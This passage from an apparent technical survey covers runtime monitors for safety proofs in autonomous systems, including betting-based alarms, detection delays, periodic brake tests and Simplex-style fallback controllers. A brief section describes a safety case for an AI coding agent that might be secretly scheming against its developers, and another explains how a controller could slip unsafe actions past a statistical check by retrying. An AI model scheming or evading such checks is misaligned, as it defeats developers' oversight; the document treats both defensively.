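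### Choosing bets without knowing the wind

These calculations assume that the strength of the wind is known in advance. The bet designed for a success probability of 0.95 gains wealth only if more than about 91 per cent of moves succeed. If the true success probability is 0.90, the model is wrong, but this bet loses wealth and will probably never raise an alarm.

A real monitor must learn its bets from observations, and what it can learn depends on the information the bets use. Kurečka and colleagues compare several monitor designs on a line of 13 cells, with an agent that tries to move left 90 per cent of the time. Wind reduces the success probability of leftward moves to 0.55.

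| What the bets depend on | Steps to an alarm with the best fixed rule | Steps to an alarm when learning |
|---|---|---|
| The true probabilities, for reference | 130 | |
| The model's prediction and the agent's position | 175 | 350 |
| A score for the model's prediction | 650 | 1,200 |
| A separate estimate for each cell and direction | | 2,100 |

The monitor with separate estimates has to learn about the wind separately in each cell, although the wind is the same everywhere. The position-based monitor pools evidence from all cells and can bet directly on the right-hand neighbour.

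The score-based monitor uses a *scoring rule*, which grades a prediction by the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. In this design, the score depends only on that probability, so the monitor records that something with a predicted probability of 25 per cent happened, but not whether the agent went left or right. The wind changes the chance of a slip from the predicted 25 per cent to 5 per cent for rightward moves and 45 per cent for leftward ones. If the agent moves in both directions equally often, the average is still 25 per cent, so the monitor can't detect the wind however long it runs.

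The new monitor learns how to bet by dividing its wealth equally among 300 betting rules drawn at random beforehand. Successful rules soon hold most of the wealth. The total is always at least 1/300 of what the best of these rules would have earned with all the wealth, so not knowing the best rule lowers log wealth by at most ln 300, or about 5.7. In the windy grid with an agent that always moves right, the monitor takes about 112 steps to gain this much log wealth.

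The main experiments covered 925 cases in 23 environments. Eighteen environments were standard test models, such as communication protocols, and the researchers distorted their probabilities in nine ways. The other five were windy grids. Each case had 300 runs of 10,000 steps. In each of the 148 cases where the model was right, fewer than 5 per cent of runs had a false alarm.

A reference monitor given the true probabilities raised an alarm in 210,221 runs. The mixture of 300 rules missed 5.0 per cent of these, the score-based monitor 15.8 per cent, and the monitor with separate estimates 21.5 per cent. On the windy grids, the mixture detected the wind in nearly twice as many runs when it also used the agent's coordinates.

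These results favour monitors that share evidence between similar situations, but someone has to decide what counts as similar. Coordinates work well here because the wind always pushes the same way. The time of day would be more useful than coordinates for a floor that becomes slippery every evening.

### Testing a barrier certificate

Cao and colleagues use betting to test a barrier certificate, in particular its condition that the function B doesn't rise in expectation. Their monitor needs no model of the dynamics and only calculates B at each step. If B changes by Δ, the monitor multiplies its wealth by

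1 + λΔ

where λ is a stake that it chose before the step. If the certificate's condition holds, Δ is at most zero on average, so the bet is fair. The stake may not exceed 1/B. Since B can't fall by more than its current value, this keeps the wealth from becoming negative.

With the largest permitted stake, the wealth is always B divided by its starting value. For the ramp with two parcels, B starts at 2.2 per cent. An alarm at α = 5 per cent requires a wealth of 1/α = 20, so B must reach 44 per cent. It does so at nine parcels, and a tenth would block the emergency exit.

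Cao and colleagues instead choose λ from recent changes in B and don't bet while B has mostly been falling, which saves the monitor's wealth for later bets. They tested this on two simulated systems with invalid certificates. If a certificate is valid, the monitor should raise alarms in at most 5 per cent of runs. The adaptive monitor exceeded that rate from nearly 80 per cent of the starting states, while the monitor with the largest stake exceeded it from 18 per cent in one system and 24 per cent in the other.

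Their monitor restarts with a wealth of 1 in every run. This works for long runs, but runs on the ramp are too short. If the real probability of another parcel is 0.5 instead of 0.4, the fastest test needs about 147 minutes on average, but the ramp is empty or blocked after an average of 16. A useful monitor would have to carry its wealth over between shifts. Because the monitor restarts, the false-alarm bound also applies to each run separately, so 100 runs at α = 5 per cent may produce five false alarms on average. If this is too many, Cao and colleagues suggest dividing α among the runs.

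### Earlier alarms for a robot arm

If a run has a known maximum length K, its designer can let the alarm threshold change over time. Cao and colleagues use the threshold

a^(K − t)/α

at step t. With a = 1, it is constant. A value above 1 makes the threshold start high and fall to 1/α, which suppresses alarms caused by brief fluctuations at the start. With a value below 1, it starts low and rises to 1/α, so alarms come earlier, but the false-alarm bound increases to as much as α/a^(K − 1). Cao and colleagues show that this can't be avoided: a threshold that is fixed in advance and falls below 1/α at any step can't keep the bound at α for every fair sequence of bets.

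The researchers tested the trade-off on a simulated robot arm controlled by a *vision-language-action* model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The arm had to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate or put a wine bottle on a rack. They introduced six faults, such as rotating the movement commands by 90 or 180 degrees or pushing the hand with a constant force. A run counted as unsafe if the arm left a set workspace. When the monitor raised an alarm, the arm stopped and locked its joints.

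There were 180 faulty runs of up to 300 steps, and α was 10 per cent.

| Threshold | Bound on false alarms per run | Faulty runs with an alarm | Unsafe faulty runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stop | | | 83 |
| Falls from 546 to 10 | 10% | 63 | 65 |
| Constant at 10 | 10% | 131 | 40 |
| Rises from 3.7 to 10 | 27% | 137 | 19 |

The rising threshold prevented more unsafe runs than any other threshold, but its guarantee against false alarms is much weaker. No threshold triggered an alarm in 30 runs without a fault, although 30 runs are too few to measure a low false-alarm rate. Evaluating the barrier and the monitor took 0.43 ms per step on average, less than 1 per cent of the 50 ms between the robot's commands.

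Even with the rising threshold, the monitor was too slow for some faults. With the strongest push or the larger rotations, the arm sometimes left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, less than two seconds, before there was enough evidence to raise an alarm. The barrier was a neural network trained on only 20 fault-free runs per task, and nobody had proved that it was valid even without faults. The experiment therefore shows that the alarm can be useful in practice, but not that the arm had a safety guarantee to begin with.

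### What an alarm means

As with the bouncing ball, an alarm means only that the observations no longer support the model or the certificate, not that an accident is coming. In the robot experiment, a constant 10-newton push triggered alarms in 15 of 30 runs, but the arm would have stayed in its workspace in all 30 without intervention. It completed its task in 12 of these runs without the protective stop and in 10 with it. On one of the simulated systems with an invalid certificate, 47 per cent of a million runs raised an alarm, but none became unsafe. These alarms were not false in the statistical sense, because the certificate's condition had failed.

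A company needs to know how often its models fail to work out how much to trust an alarm. A false-alarm probability of α = 5 per cent doesn't mean that the model is wrong with a probability of 95 per cent when an alarm is raised. Suppose the company runs 1,000 robots, and the model is wrong for ten of them. The monitors might detect all ten and also raise up to 50 false alarms on average, so most of the alarms could be false.

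### Monitors that estimate the danger

In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) estimate the danger directly, using a *hidden Markov model* learned from simulated runs. In such a model, the true state changes at random and the monitor receives only noisy signs of it. In one example, a plane is about to land on a runway with vehicles on it, and its cameras don't always report the vehicles' positions correctly. The monitor uses the camera readings so far to calculate the probability that the plane and a vehicle will come too close within a set number of steps, and raises an alarm if that probability is too high.

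The learned model has an interval for the probability of each transition between states, and the monitor reports the highest risk these intervals allow. If the true probabilities lie within the intervals, the reported risk is never lower than the estimate of an ideal monitor that knows the true model and sees the same readings.

In a test with two robots that might collide, a monitor that used a single number for each probability underestimated the risk for almost half of the observed sequences. A monitor that used intervals almost always overestimated it. The difference matters most in rare situations, where an estimate from a few samples can be far too low, while an interval stays wide until more data come in. In a similar test, the interval monitor took about 20 ms per estimate, compared with 1.8 ms for the single-number monitor.

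The interval monitor's caution depends on a model that includes the relevant parts of the state. When the researchers left some of these out of a model of snakes and ladders, the interval monitor underestimated the risk for some sequences too. On the two largest airport models, all the learned monitors, including this one, were far from the ideal monitor.

Such a monitor relies on its learned model without testing it. If vehicles on the real runway drive faster than those in the simulator, the calculated risk may stay low until a collision is unavoidable. Designers could add a betting monitor that checks the learned intervals against the camera readings. An alarm from the first monitor would mean that the model predicts danger, while one from the betting monitor would mean that the model's predictions may be unreliable, so the two would require different responses.

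### When no alarm comes

A wrong model can go undetected for a long time. Giacobbe and colleagues weakened a simulated controller by 5 per cent, which violated the certificate's condition at every step. Each of their three monitors missed the violation in more than half of the 50 runs. When they weakened the controller by 20 per cent, all three monitors detected the violation in every run, after a median of 1,300 to 2,300 observations.

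Violations that occur only in some states are harder to find because averaging over the whole run can hide them. In a simulated building that lost 8 per cent more heat than its model assumed, the condition failed about a quarter of the time. Two monitors, one that weighted all past observations equally and one that favoured recent observations, missed the violation in all 50 runs. A third, which gave more weight to observations from similar states, detected it in all 50, but after a median of about 3,000 observations.

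In Kurečka and colleagues' experiments, even the reference monitor that knew the true probabilities raised no alarm in about a tenth of the runs where the model was wrong, presumably because some deviations were too small or affected states that the run rarely visited. No betting strategy can provide evidence about parts of the grid that the agent never enters.

Low wealth isn't evidence for the model either, since a badly chosen bet also loses wealth when the model is wrong. To learn something from the absence of an alarm, an operator has to work out which deviations the monitor would probably have detected by now. If the wind had raised the success probability to 0.95 from the start, a monitor with the best bet would have less than a 1 per cent chance of raising no alarm within 300 steps. So 300 steps without an alarm are good evidence against a wind of that strength, but they barely help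 to distinguish a true success probability of 0.85 from one of 0.86.

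## What the guarantee is worth between a violation and its detection

A monitor that is certain to raise an alarm eventually may still raise it too late. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) describes 20 simulated runs of an aircraft taxiing along a runway. A neural network trained in clear morning weather estimated the aircraft's position from camera images. Rain began 20 seconds into each run. The estimates deteriorated at once, and the aircraft ran off the runway every time.

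A monitored system goes through four stages when an assumption fails:

1. The assumption becomes false, for example because it starts to rain.
2. Evidence appears, such as images that look unlike the training images.
3. The monitor raises an alarm.
4. The system reaches a safe state, for example because the aircraft has stopped.

The detection delay ends at stage 3, and the response time ends at stage 4. In the rain, evidence appears almost immediately, but for the braking vehicle it may take hours, because the vehicle can drive on a wet floor without braking hard.

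### Splitting the risk

The proof about the main controller stops applying at stage 1, so the total risk up to the safe state has two parts:

P(harm) ≤ P(harm while the assumption holds) + P(harm after it fails but before the safe state)

The proof bounds only the first part, which is zero for the vehicle and 2.2 per cent for the warehouse ramp. The second part depends on how often the assumption fails, how long the system then runs without protection, and how dangerous that time is.

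*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) adds up risks in a similar way for a system in which a verifier decides at each step which actions are permissible. The design-time certificate has a residual risk η, and each step adds a risk that the verifier permits an action it should have blocked. If η is 0.1 per cent and each of 1,000 steps adds one in a million, the total risk is at most 0.2 per cent. Over a million steps, the per-step risks alone would add up to 100 per cent, making the bound useless however small η is.

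### Why few false alarms don't mean little harm

The false-alarm probability α describes only what happens while the assumption holds, so it doesn't limit the risk between a violation and its detection. A monitor that never raises an alarm has an α of zero, but it leaves the system unprotected for as long as a violation lasts. In the windy grid, two monitors with the same α of 5 per cent took 112 and 436 steps to detect the same wind. Lowering α usually lengthens the delay, because the monitor needs more evidence before it raises an alarm.

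Giacobbe and colleagues prove their bound on false alarms but mostly rely on experiments to show how well their monitors detect violations. They do prove one bound on the delay. Suppose the certificate's condition fails at every step, and the monitor's evidence, which it scores between −1 and 1, averages at least s per step. If the monitor has put wealth ρ on a bet of the right size, it raises an alarm within N steps with probability at least 1 − γ, provided that

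N ≥ (8/s²) · ln(1/(αργ))

With s = 0.1, α and γ both 5 per cent, and all the initial wealth on this bet, N is about 4,800, or about eight minutes at ten steps per second. The bound doesn't cover weaker or intermittent violations.

A designer who wants to limit harm needs to know a time that the detection delay will exceed only with a small, stated probability. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025) calls this time the *latency* and describes the problem of keeping both latency and false alarms low over a finite run as largely open. Most of the theory instead bounds the average delay, which can be one second even if one delay in a hundred lasts a minute.

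Some researchers do control missed alarms, but only under further assumptions. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (2025) checks that a monitor raises an alarm for every dangerous sequence of observations up to a fixed length, and for no safe one. This check requires a known model of the system, so the proof that the monitor misses nothing would fail if the model were wrong. Sinha and colleagues calibrate their monitor on trial runs, including some in the new conditions, to limit the chance that it misses an excessive error at any time during a run. Their guarantee requires the trial runs to be representative of later ones, so a monitor calibrated in rain would have no guarantee in fog.

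A third way is to measure the monitor like any other imperfect component. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) summarises work by Kaczmarek, who derives a bound on the risk of failure over a fixed period from a monitor's measured rates of missed and false alarms and the distribution of its delays. The bound is only as reliable as those measurements, which may not apply to a type of violation that was not tested.

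### One chance in a million per step

If nothing is known about detection, a cautious calculation can treat every failure of the model as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues give such a bound in a footnote to their framework for guaranteed safe AI. Suppose a proof shows that a policy meets its specification for n steps relative to the world model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step. Then the probability that the real system meets the specification is at least

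(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε of one in a million and a million steps, this is about 37 per cent. A vehicle whose controller acts every 0.1 s takes a million steps in 28 hours. To get 99 per cent over the same period, ε would have to be about one in a hundred million.

The proof has to show that the policy always meets the specification in the model, not just with high probability. And ε has to be the chance that the model fails at each step, given that it was right at every earlier step. If ε is instead the unconditional chance of failure at each step, exactly one failure could occur in every run of a million steps. The best general lower bound on the probability of safety is then 1 − nε, which is zero here.

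The value of ε also needs evidence. By a standard statistical rule, supporting an ε of one in a million with 95 per cent confidence takes about three million independent steps without a violation, or 83 hours of driving. An ε of one in a hundred million takes nearly a year of driving day and night, and somebody has to be sure of noticing any violation that occurs.

However, the bound is pessimistic, because it does not account for luck, detection or a fallback. A wrong model often does no harm, for example when the vehicle crosses a wet patch without needing to brake.

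### An alarm 0.9 seconds before the crash

In the worst case on the slippery floor, the vehicle starts to brake 8.3 m from the obstacle, and its brakes deliver only 3 m/s². Its speed v at the obstacle follows from

v² = 10² − 2 · 3 · 8.3 ≈ 50

so it hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s. The table shows the last two seconds, counted from the start of braking.

| Time | Distance to the obstacle | What happens |
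|---|---|---|
| −0.83 s | 16.7 m | Last chance to avoid the collision by full braking |
| −0.10 s | 9.3 m | The controller decides to hold its speed once more |
| 0 s | 8.3 m | The brakes come on |
| 0.10 s | 7.3 m | The first evidence appears, and the monitor raises an alarm |
| 0.98 s | 0 m | Impact at 7 m/s |

The alarm comes 0.9 s before the impact, which is 0.9 s too late to prevent it. A faster monitor would hardly help, since this one needs only a single measurement. Just watching the readings can't help either, because they contain no information about the floor until the vehicle brakes. By then it is already braking as hard as it can, so the alarm can't trigger a stronger response.

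### Testing the brakes every six minutes

The vehicle can test the floor's grip by braking when it doesn't have to. It has to brake hard, because the wet floor still allows 3 m/s² and a gentle test at 2 m/s² would give the same result on either floor. Full braking for 0.1 s reduces the speed by 0.6 m/s on the dry floor but only 0.3 m/s on the wet one.

Suppose the vehicle tests its brakes every 0.1 hours, or six minutes. The floor becomes slippery about once per 100 hours and stays slippery until a test reveals it. Emergencies, in which the vehicle needs its full braking power, occur about once per 10 hours. The uncovered risk follows in three steps:

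- The floor becomes slippery 0.01 times per hour.
- This is equally likely to happen at any time between two tests, so the vehicle drives on the slippery floor for 0.05 hours on average before the next test.
- In 0.05 hours, an emergency occurs with a probability of about 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005.

Multiplying 0.01 by 0.005 gives 5 × 10⁻⁵ crashes per hour, or one every 20,000 hours. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles would have one crash every 20 hours of operation, even though each vehicle has a valid proof that it never crashes.

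| Time between tests | Average time on a slippery floor before a test | Crashes per hour |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | | 9 × 10⁻³ |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 6 minutes | 3 minutes | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 36 seconds | 18 seconds | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |

Without tests, the problem goes undetected until the first emergency on a slippery floor causes a crash, about once per 110 hours. The six-minute test reduces this risk by a factor of about 180. Reducing it by another factor of ten takes ten times as many tests, and each test jolts the load, wears the tyres and may surprise a driver behind.

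In the same scenario, a floor that becomes slippery once per 100 hours gives an ε of about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per step. Over a million steps, the bound of Dalrymple and colleagues, which leaves out the brake tests, guarantees only a 76 per cent chance of safety. With the tests included, the chance is about 99.9 per cent.

Engineers have long used this calculation for equipment that can fail unnoticed. IEC 61508, the general international standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, covers devices such as emergency shutdown valves, which may sit idle for months. A *proof test* is a periodic check for hidden faults in such a device. If dangerous faults arise at rate λ and the tests are a time τ apart, the device is out of order for a fraction λτ/2 of the time, which is also roughly its probability of failing when needed. For the vehicle, λτ/2 is 0.01 × 0.1/2, or 5 × 10⁻⁴. Multiplying by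 0.1 emergencies per hour again gives 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. The standard covers equipment faults rather than conditions such as a wet floor, but the arithmetic is the same.

The calculation assumes, among other things, that emergencies are unrelated to the state of the floor. If a burst pipe makes the floor wet and also sends people running across it, emergencies might be ten times as frequent while it is wet, and so would crashes. Similarly, *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components* points out that a missed software deadline may matter little while a system is running steadily but a great deal during a critical manoeuvre.

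The response also has to be immediate. If the vehicle takes a minute to slow down after a failed test, the average exposure grows from three minutes to four, and the risk rises to 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ per hour.

When the vehicle can see an obstacle from a distance, testing its brakes on every approach, at any point more than 16.7 m away, is better than testing at fixed times. If the brakes turn out to be weak, the vehicle keeps braking until it stops. This doesn't help when someone steps out from behind a shelf 12 m ahead, or when the wet patch begins after the place where the vehicle tested its brakes.

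### How much time there is to react

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, defines the *fault-tolerant time interval* as the shortest time in which a fault can lead to a hazardous event if no safety mechanism intervenes. The vehicle has to detect and respond to the fault within this interval.

Suppose the floor becomes slippery when the vehicle is 20 m from the obstacle. Without a safety mechanism, the vehicle drives on for 1.2 s, brakes, and crashes about 2.1 s after the change. But after only 0.33 s it is within 16.7 m of the obstacle, and from then on full braking can't prevent the crash, so the alarm has to come before that point.

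In Al-Eryani's terms, the vehicle has to stay within the *recoverable set*, which contains all states from which the fallback can still keep the system safe. On the slippery floor at 10 m/s, a distance of 12 m is safe in the sense that nothing has happened yet, but it isn't recoverable. The system must be unable to leave the recoverable set at any point during the delay, whatever happens. Part of this delay is easy to forget, because the output of a monitor that uses the last ten readings, for example, may reflect a situation that is already nine readings old.

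*Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (Nigam and Talcott, 2023) automates two proofs that correspond to the two halves of this requirement. One shows that the monitor samples often enough, and the other shows that the system returns to a lower level of risk within a fixed time. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that developers write down a response and a deadline for every condition they monitor, because an alarm is useless once it is too late to intervene safely.

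A check that doesn't involve chance can have a firm upper limit on its detection delay. *A SysML v2 Domain Library for ROS2 Robot Architectures* (2026) describes a monitor that checks whether a robot's running software still matches its planned architecture. The paper assumes that samples are at most h apart, that a change takes at most δ to show up in the data, and that the monitor reports its decision within η. Under these assumptions, if a violation lasts long enough, the alarm comes at most h + δ + η after the violation begins. The monitor runs through its checks about every five seconds, in which time a vehicle at 10 m/s covers 50 m. Checking at this interval is fine for a missing software component that matters only in the long run, but far too slow for brakes.

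### Larger margins

If a system can move towards harm only at a limited rate, extra distance can make up for a delay. Malik (2026), in *CIPS*, gives the example of a vehicle that must stay at least 3 m behind another. In the worst case, the gap shrinks at 8.5 m/s. The follower evaluates its information only every 0.3 s, and a new message takes 0.1 s to arrive. During these 0.4 s the gap can shrink by 3.4 m, so the follower has to request an update before the gap falls below 6.4 m.

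Designers can treat the detection delay in the same way. If the obstacle may start moving towards the braking vehicle at up to 2 m/s, and the monitor and controller together need half a second to react, one more metre of distance covers the delay. The vehicle will then keep a metre more than it needs on almost every trip, which takes extra time or floor space.

A margin fails if the violation is worse or the alarm slower than its designer assumed. Statistical monitors require an especially large margin. Even the best bet needed about 59 steps on average to detect the wind in the grid. At ten steps per second, a vehicle moving at 10 m/s would travel 59 m in that time, and much farther in a run where detection was unusually slow.

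Some kinds of harm add up gradually, which makes them easier to bound. *Structure-Dependent Regret and Constraint Violation Bounds for Online Convex Optimization* (2026) studies programs that make repeated choices under limits that change without warning. If a change takes D rounds to detect, and the program can exceed the limit by at most B per round, each change adds harm of the order of D · B. For example, a factory that can exceed its emission limit by at most 5 kg per hour can emit up to 20 kg too much if a change in the limit goes undetected for four hours. The paper's own detector needs only one round, but it receives the exact limits after every choice, without noise. A bound on total harm is also of little use when a single violation can cause a fatal collision.

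### Proofs that still hold after the violation

Another way to cover the delay is to prove the guarantee under a weaker assumption that still holds after the violation. Mitsch and Platzer mention that a model can include wheel slip as a disturbance, which lets the real braking rate differ from the commanded one by a stated amount. If the vehicle's proof allows for 3 m/s², nobody has to detect a wet floor in time, but the vehicle has to drive more slowly on dry floors too.

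Designers who don't want to accept that drawback can keep the strong assumption for the full guarantee and prove a lesser one under the weaker assumption. The vehicle that assumes it can brake at 6 m/s² always has at least half the distance it would need to stop at 3 m/s². On any floor that allows 3 m/s², it therefore hits a stationary obstacle at no more than 71 per cent of the speed at which it began to brake. From 10 m/s, that is 7 m/s, as in the crash above. This second guarantee holds from the moment the floor becomes wet and needs no monitor, but it is much less attractive than "no collision". It also fails on ice, where a vehicle braking at 1 m/s² from the same speed would hit the obstacle at 9.1 m/s.

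A proof can also account for delayed observations. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) builds shields for systems that receive their observations late, by solving a game in which the shield must choose safe actions using old information. The longer the delay, the fewer actions the shield permits, and at some point it may permit none. The guarantee covers a known delay in the data, but not the unknown time before anyone realises that the game's rules were wrong.

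### Holding back what can't be undone

Late detection of a violation does less harm if the system has done nothing irreversible in the meantime. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2026), a survey of algorithms that rely on predictions, notes that late feedback can improve future predictions but cannot repair an irreversible action. This is why ModelPlex checks commands before they take effect.

Software leaves more room for this approach than driving does. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through a safety case for an AI coding agent that might be scheming, meaning secretly working against its developers. The safety case claims that the developers will shut the agent down once they confirm that it is scheming. The agent's code could reach a product before then, so the proposed safeguard is to review all code before it is merged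 and keep it out of anything important until it passes. The review can then take an hour or a week without adding to the risk.

Developers will still discover some violations after a merge, for example when an analysis of the agent's past contributions reveals a pattern. They then trace everything the agent has contributed since the last version known to be clean, remove it from every build, and hold it until someone has checked it again.

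Quarantine also delays all the harmless code. It fails if the review misses something, and it works only for effects that stay where people can find them. Developers can remove a faulty module from a product, but they can't take back customers' passwords that it has already sent to a stranger.

### Permissions that expire

Most monitors let a system continue until they report a problem. Designers can instead let it continue only for a limited time after each confirmation that conditions are safe. Malik calculates how long a safety certificate remains usable after its last update. If the follower in the earlier example learns that the gap is 20 m, the gap will take at least 1.6 s to shrink to 6.4 m, the distance at which the follower needs new information. The follower can therefore rely on that message for only 1.6 s.

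For the braking vehicle, a successful brake test could allow driving at 10 m/s for the next six minutes. If no further test succeeds in that time, the vehicle slows to 7.2 m/s, the speed that is safe on a wet floor. It therefore slows down even if the test program crashes, a failure that an ordinary monitor would miss because a crashed program raises no alarms. The disadvantage is that a broken sensor or a lost connection also slows down vehicles that have nothing else wrong with them.

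Expiry limits the time without protection but doesn't eliminate it. If the floor becomes wet one minute after a test, the vehicle is still allowed to drive too fast for another five minutes. The calculated lifetime can also be wrong. For example, 1.6 s is too long if the gap can shrink faster than 8.5 m/s.

Switching to the fallback also takes time. *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026) schedules renewals so that a new certificate or a fallback takes over before the old certificate expires, but it assumes that the switch to the fallback is instantaneous. If the switch took 0.1 s in Malik's example, the gap could shrink by another 0.85 m, and the margin would have to be that much larger.

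### Violations that end before anyone notices

A violation may be over before a monitor can detect it. The robot software monitor can miss any fault that disappears between two of its samples. Statistical monitors can miss a violation if the evidence stops before there is enough to raise an alarm. Giacobbe and colleagues tested five versions of a monitor, each looking back over a different length of time, on a temporary fault. Only one detected it in more than half of the runs. Splitting the wealth equally among the five also worked, though the median delay rose from 766 to 914 observations.

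Periodic tests do little to reduce the risk from brief violations. Suppose each slippery spell lasts only 36 seconds, because the floor dries quickly. A test every six minutes falls within such a spell one time in ten, and by then half of the spell has passed on average, so testing removes only 5 per cent of the risk from these spells. A short spell is less dangerous than one that lasts until the next test, but if short spells are ten times as frequent, they cause nearly twice as many crashes in total.

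Margins work better here, because they don't depend on detection. Suppose the vehicle starts to brake 8.3 m from the obstacle, and the first 2 m are wet. For 0.2 s it slows down at only 3 m/s² instead of 6, then brakes normally, and hits the obstacle at about 3.5 m/s. If it had started to brake one metre earlier, it would have stopped in time, even if no monitor had detected the wet patch.

The guarantee can apply again once a brief violation ends, because the proof requires only a permitted starting state and a model that is correct from then on. A vehicle that leaves the wet patch with a positive margin is as safe as it was before. If the margin is gone, the proof doesn't cover what happens next, even though every assumption is true again.

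Violations that nobody notices also distort the estimate of ε. A vehicle detects a wet patch only if it brakes there. If it brakes on one patch in a hundred, its log contains one violation for every hundred that occurred, and an engineer who relies on the log will estimate ε at a hundredth of its true value. The bound for a million steps would then be 99 per cent instead of the correct 37 per cent.

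## Fallback systems and their own assumptions

After an alarm, safety depends on the fallback system that takes over. That system usually has its own proof, which rests on its own assumptions, including that the alarm came in time.

### A capable controller, a simple one and a switch

Engineers call the usual arrangement the *Simplex architecture*. It has three parts:

- The main controller is capable, but nobody has verified it. It may be a neural network or a person.
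- The fallback controller is simple and has a safety proof.
- The switch decides at every step which of the two controls the system.

Only the fallback and the switch need a proof. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues explain in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) that this proof doesn't get harder when the main controller gets more complex, and that developers don't have to repeat it after every update. The aviation standard ASTM F3269 sets out how to use this approach, called runtime assurance, to keep complex aircraft functions within safe bounds. The research agenda *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still uses Simplex as its basis for controlling systems with learned parts.

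ARIA's original plan included a similar pair. In Dalrymple's 2024 thesis, a backup policy takes over when the verifier can't approve the high-performance one. The backup should meet the safety specification in a wider variety of situations, though it performs somewhat less well. For the braking vehicle, the backup might be a program that never exceeds the speed that is safe on a wet floor.

The main controller must not be able to bypass the switch or get an unsafe action approved by retrying. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* gives an example in which a statistical check has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly approving each unsafe action. If the errors are independent, a controller that keeps proposing unsafe actions until one passes has a 40 per cent chance of succeeding within ten attempts and a 92 per cent chance within fifty. The controller doesn't need to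 be malicious to do this, since many planners try again after a rejection. The remedy is for the switch to work out the whole set of permitted actions before it receives a proposal, and to bound the chance that the set contains any unsafe action. The bound then holds for every main controller, even a hostile one.

Hobbs and colleagues warn that runtime assurance does not remove the need for some confidence in the main controller. A fallback that fails once in 1,000 uses will fail about once every three years if the main controller needs it every day, but only about once in 1,000 years if it is needed once a year.

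### States from which the fallback can still recover

The switch has to act while the system is still in the recoverable set, where the fallback can keep it safe. If the braking vehicle's fallback is full braking at rate b, this set is all states where the distance to the obstacle is greater than v²/(2b). The switch can act only every T seconds, and at constant speed the vehicle travels vT in that time, so the switch lets the main controller hold the speed only if the distance is greater than vT + v²/(2b). This is the formula from the vehicle's original proof, in which the controller was already a Simplex switch.

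The fallback's theorem has the form

(state is recoverable when the fallback takes over) ∧ (fallback's assumptions hold) ⇒ safe from then on

If the system switches to the fallback too late, the first condition is false and the theorem no longer applies, even if the fallback works as designed. At 10 m/s on a dry floor, a vehicle that starts to brake 8 m from the obstacle instead of 8.3 m hits it at 2 m/s.

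The recoverable set depends on the fallback's assumptions. The alarm couldn't save the vehicle on the wet floor because the switch had left enough distance to stop only on a dry one. If the fallback must also work on wet floors, the switch has to leave the longer stopping distance even on dry days.

In a Simplex system, the region in which the fallback is certified limits how freely the main controller can act. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) try to loosen this limit in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. They give a mobile robot several verified fallbacks and work out during operation which region applies in the current context. The robot stayed safe in tests where they deliberately introduced faults.

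Another approach lets the main controller leave the fallback's region if it can show a way back. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Abate, Feron and Coogan, 2019) describes a design in which the main controller has to supply a sequence of future actions at every step. The switch simulates these actions, and if they lead back to the fallback's region, it carries out the first and stores the rest. If the next sequence fails the check, the system follows the stored actions back to the region, where the fallback takes over. A drone that can't land on water could cross a lake this way, because it would always have a checked route to one of the shores.

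### A recovery plan that doesn't need the camera

A stored route is of little use if following it requires the component that has just failed. Sinha and colleagues address this problem in Fallback-Safe MPC, their 2023 method for robots that rely on a neural network to interpret camera images. MPC stands for model predictive control, in which a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first and then plans again. Their version works like this:

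1. At every step, the planner makes a normal plan, which uses the network's estimates, and a fallback plan, which uses only measurements that the designers trust, such as speed.
2. The fallback plan must reach a *recovery set* within a fixed number of steps, whatever the wind and the estimation errors do within stated bounds. In the recovery set, the robot can stay safe without the network. For a drone, this could mean standing in a field with its motors off.
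3. Both plans start with the same action, so after the robot has carried it out, the rest of the fallback plan is still usable.
4. If the alarm goes off, the robot follows the rest of the last fallback plan it made before the alarm.

In one simulation, a drone had to cross a busy road without landing on it. It slowed down before the road and kept the option of landing on the near side until the planner found a way to reach the far side. A second drone, which looked for a fallback plan only after its vision failed, came down in the forbidden area. These simulations used a perfect alarm, so they test the planning but not the detection.

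A real alarm has to work with imperfect evidence. For an aircraft taxiing along a runway, Sinha and colleagues used a second network to give each image an *anomaly score*, which increases as the image looks less like the training images. They then chose the alarm threshold by *conformal prediction*, which calibrates a prediction from recorded cases without assuming a particular distribution. In each calibration run, they recorded the score when the position estimate first became too inaccurate (off by more than 1.3 m sideways or 7 degrees in heading).

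Suppose there are 99 such scores, and the threshold is the fourth lowest. If the next fault comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it falls below the threshold in about 4 cases out of 100. The general guarantee is

P(safe for the whole run) ≥ 1 − δ − 1/(n + 1) − TV

where n is the number of recorded faults and δ is a tolerance that the designer chooses. TV is the *total variation distance* between the calibration and deployment data at the moment of the first fault, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. With n = 99, δ = 4 per cent and TV = 0, the probability of safety is at least 95 per cent.

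Suppose a new kind of glare causes 30 per cent of the faults in deployment, and its scores are lower than any in the calibration data. The total variation distance (TV) is then at least 0.3, and the guarantee falls to at most 65 per cent. Sinha and colleagues note that nobody can bound this distance tightly without further assumptions. It is zero if the mix of environments stays the same and the calibration runs use the same planner with a perfect alarm.

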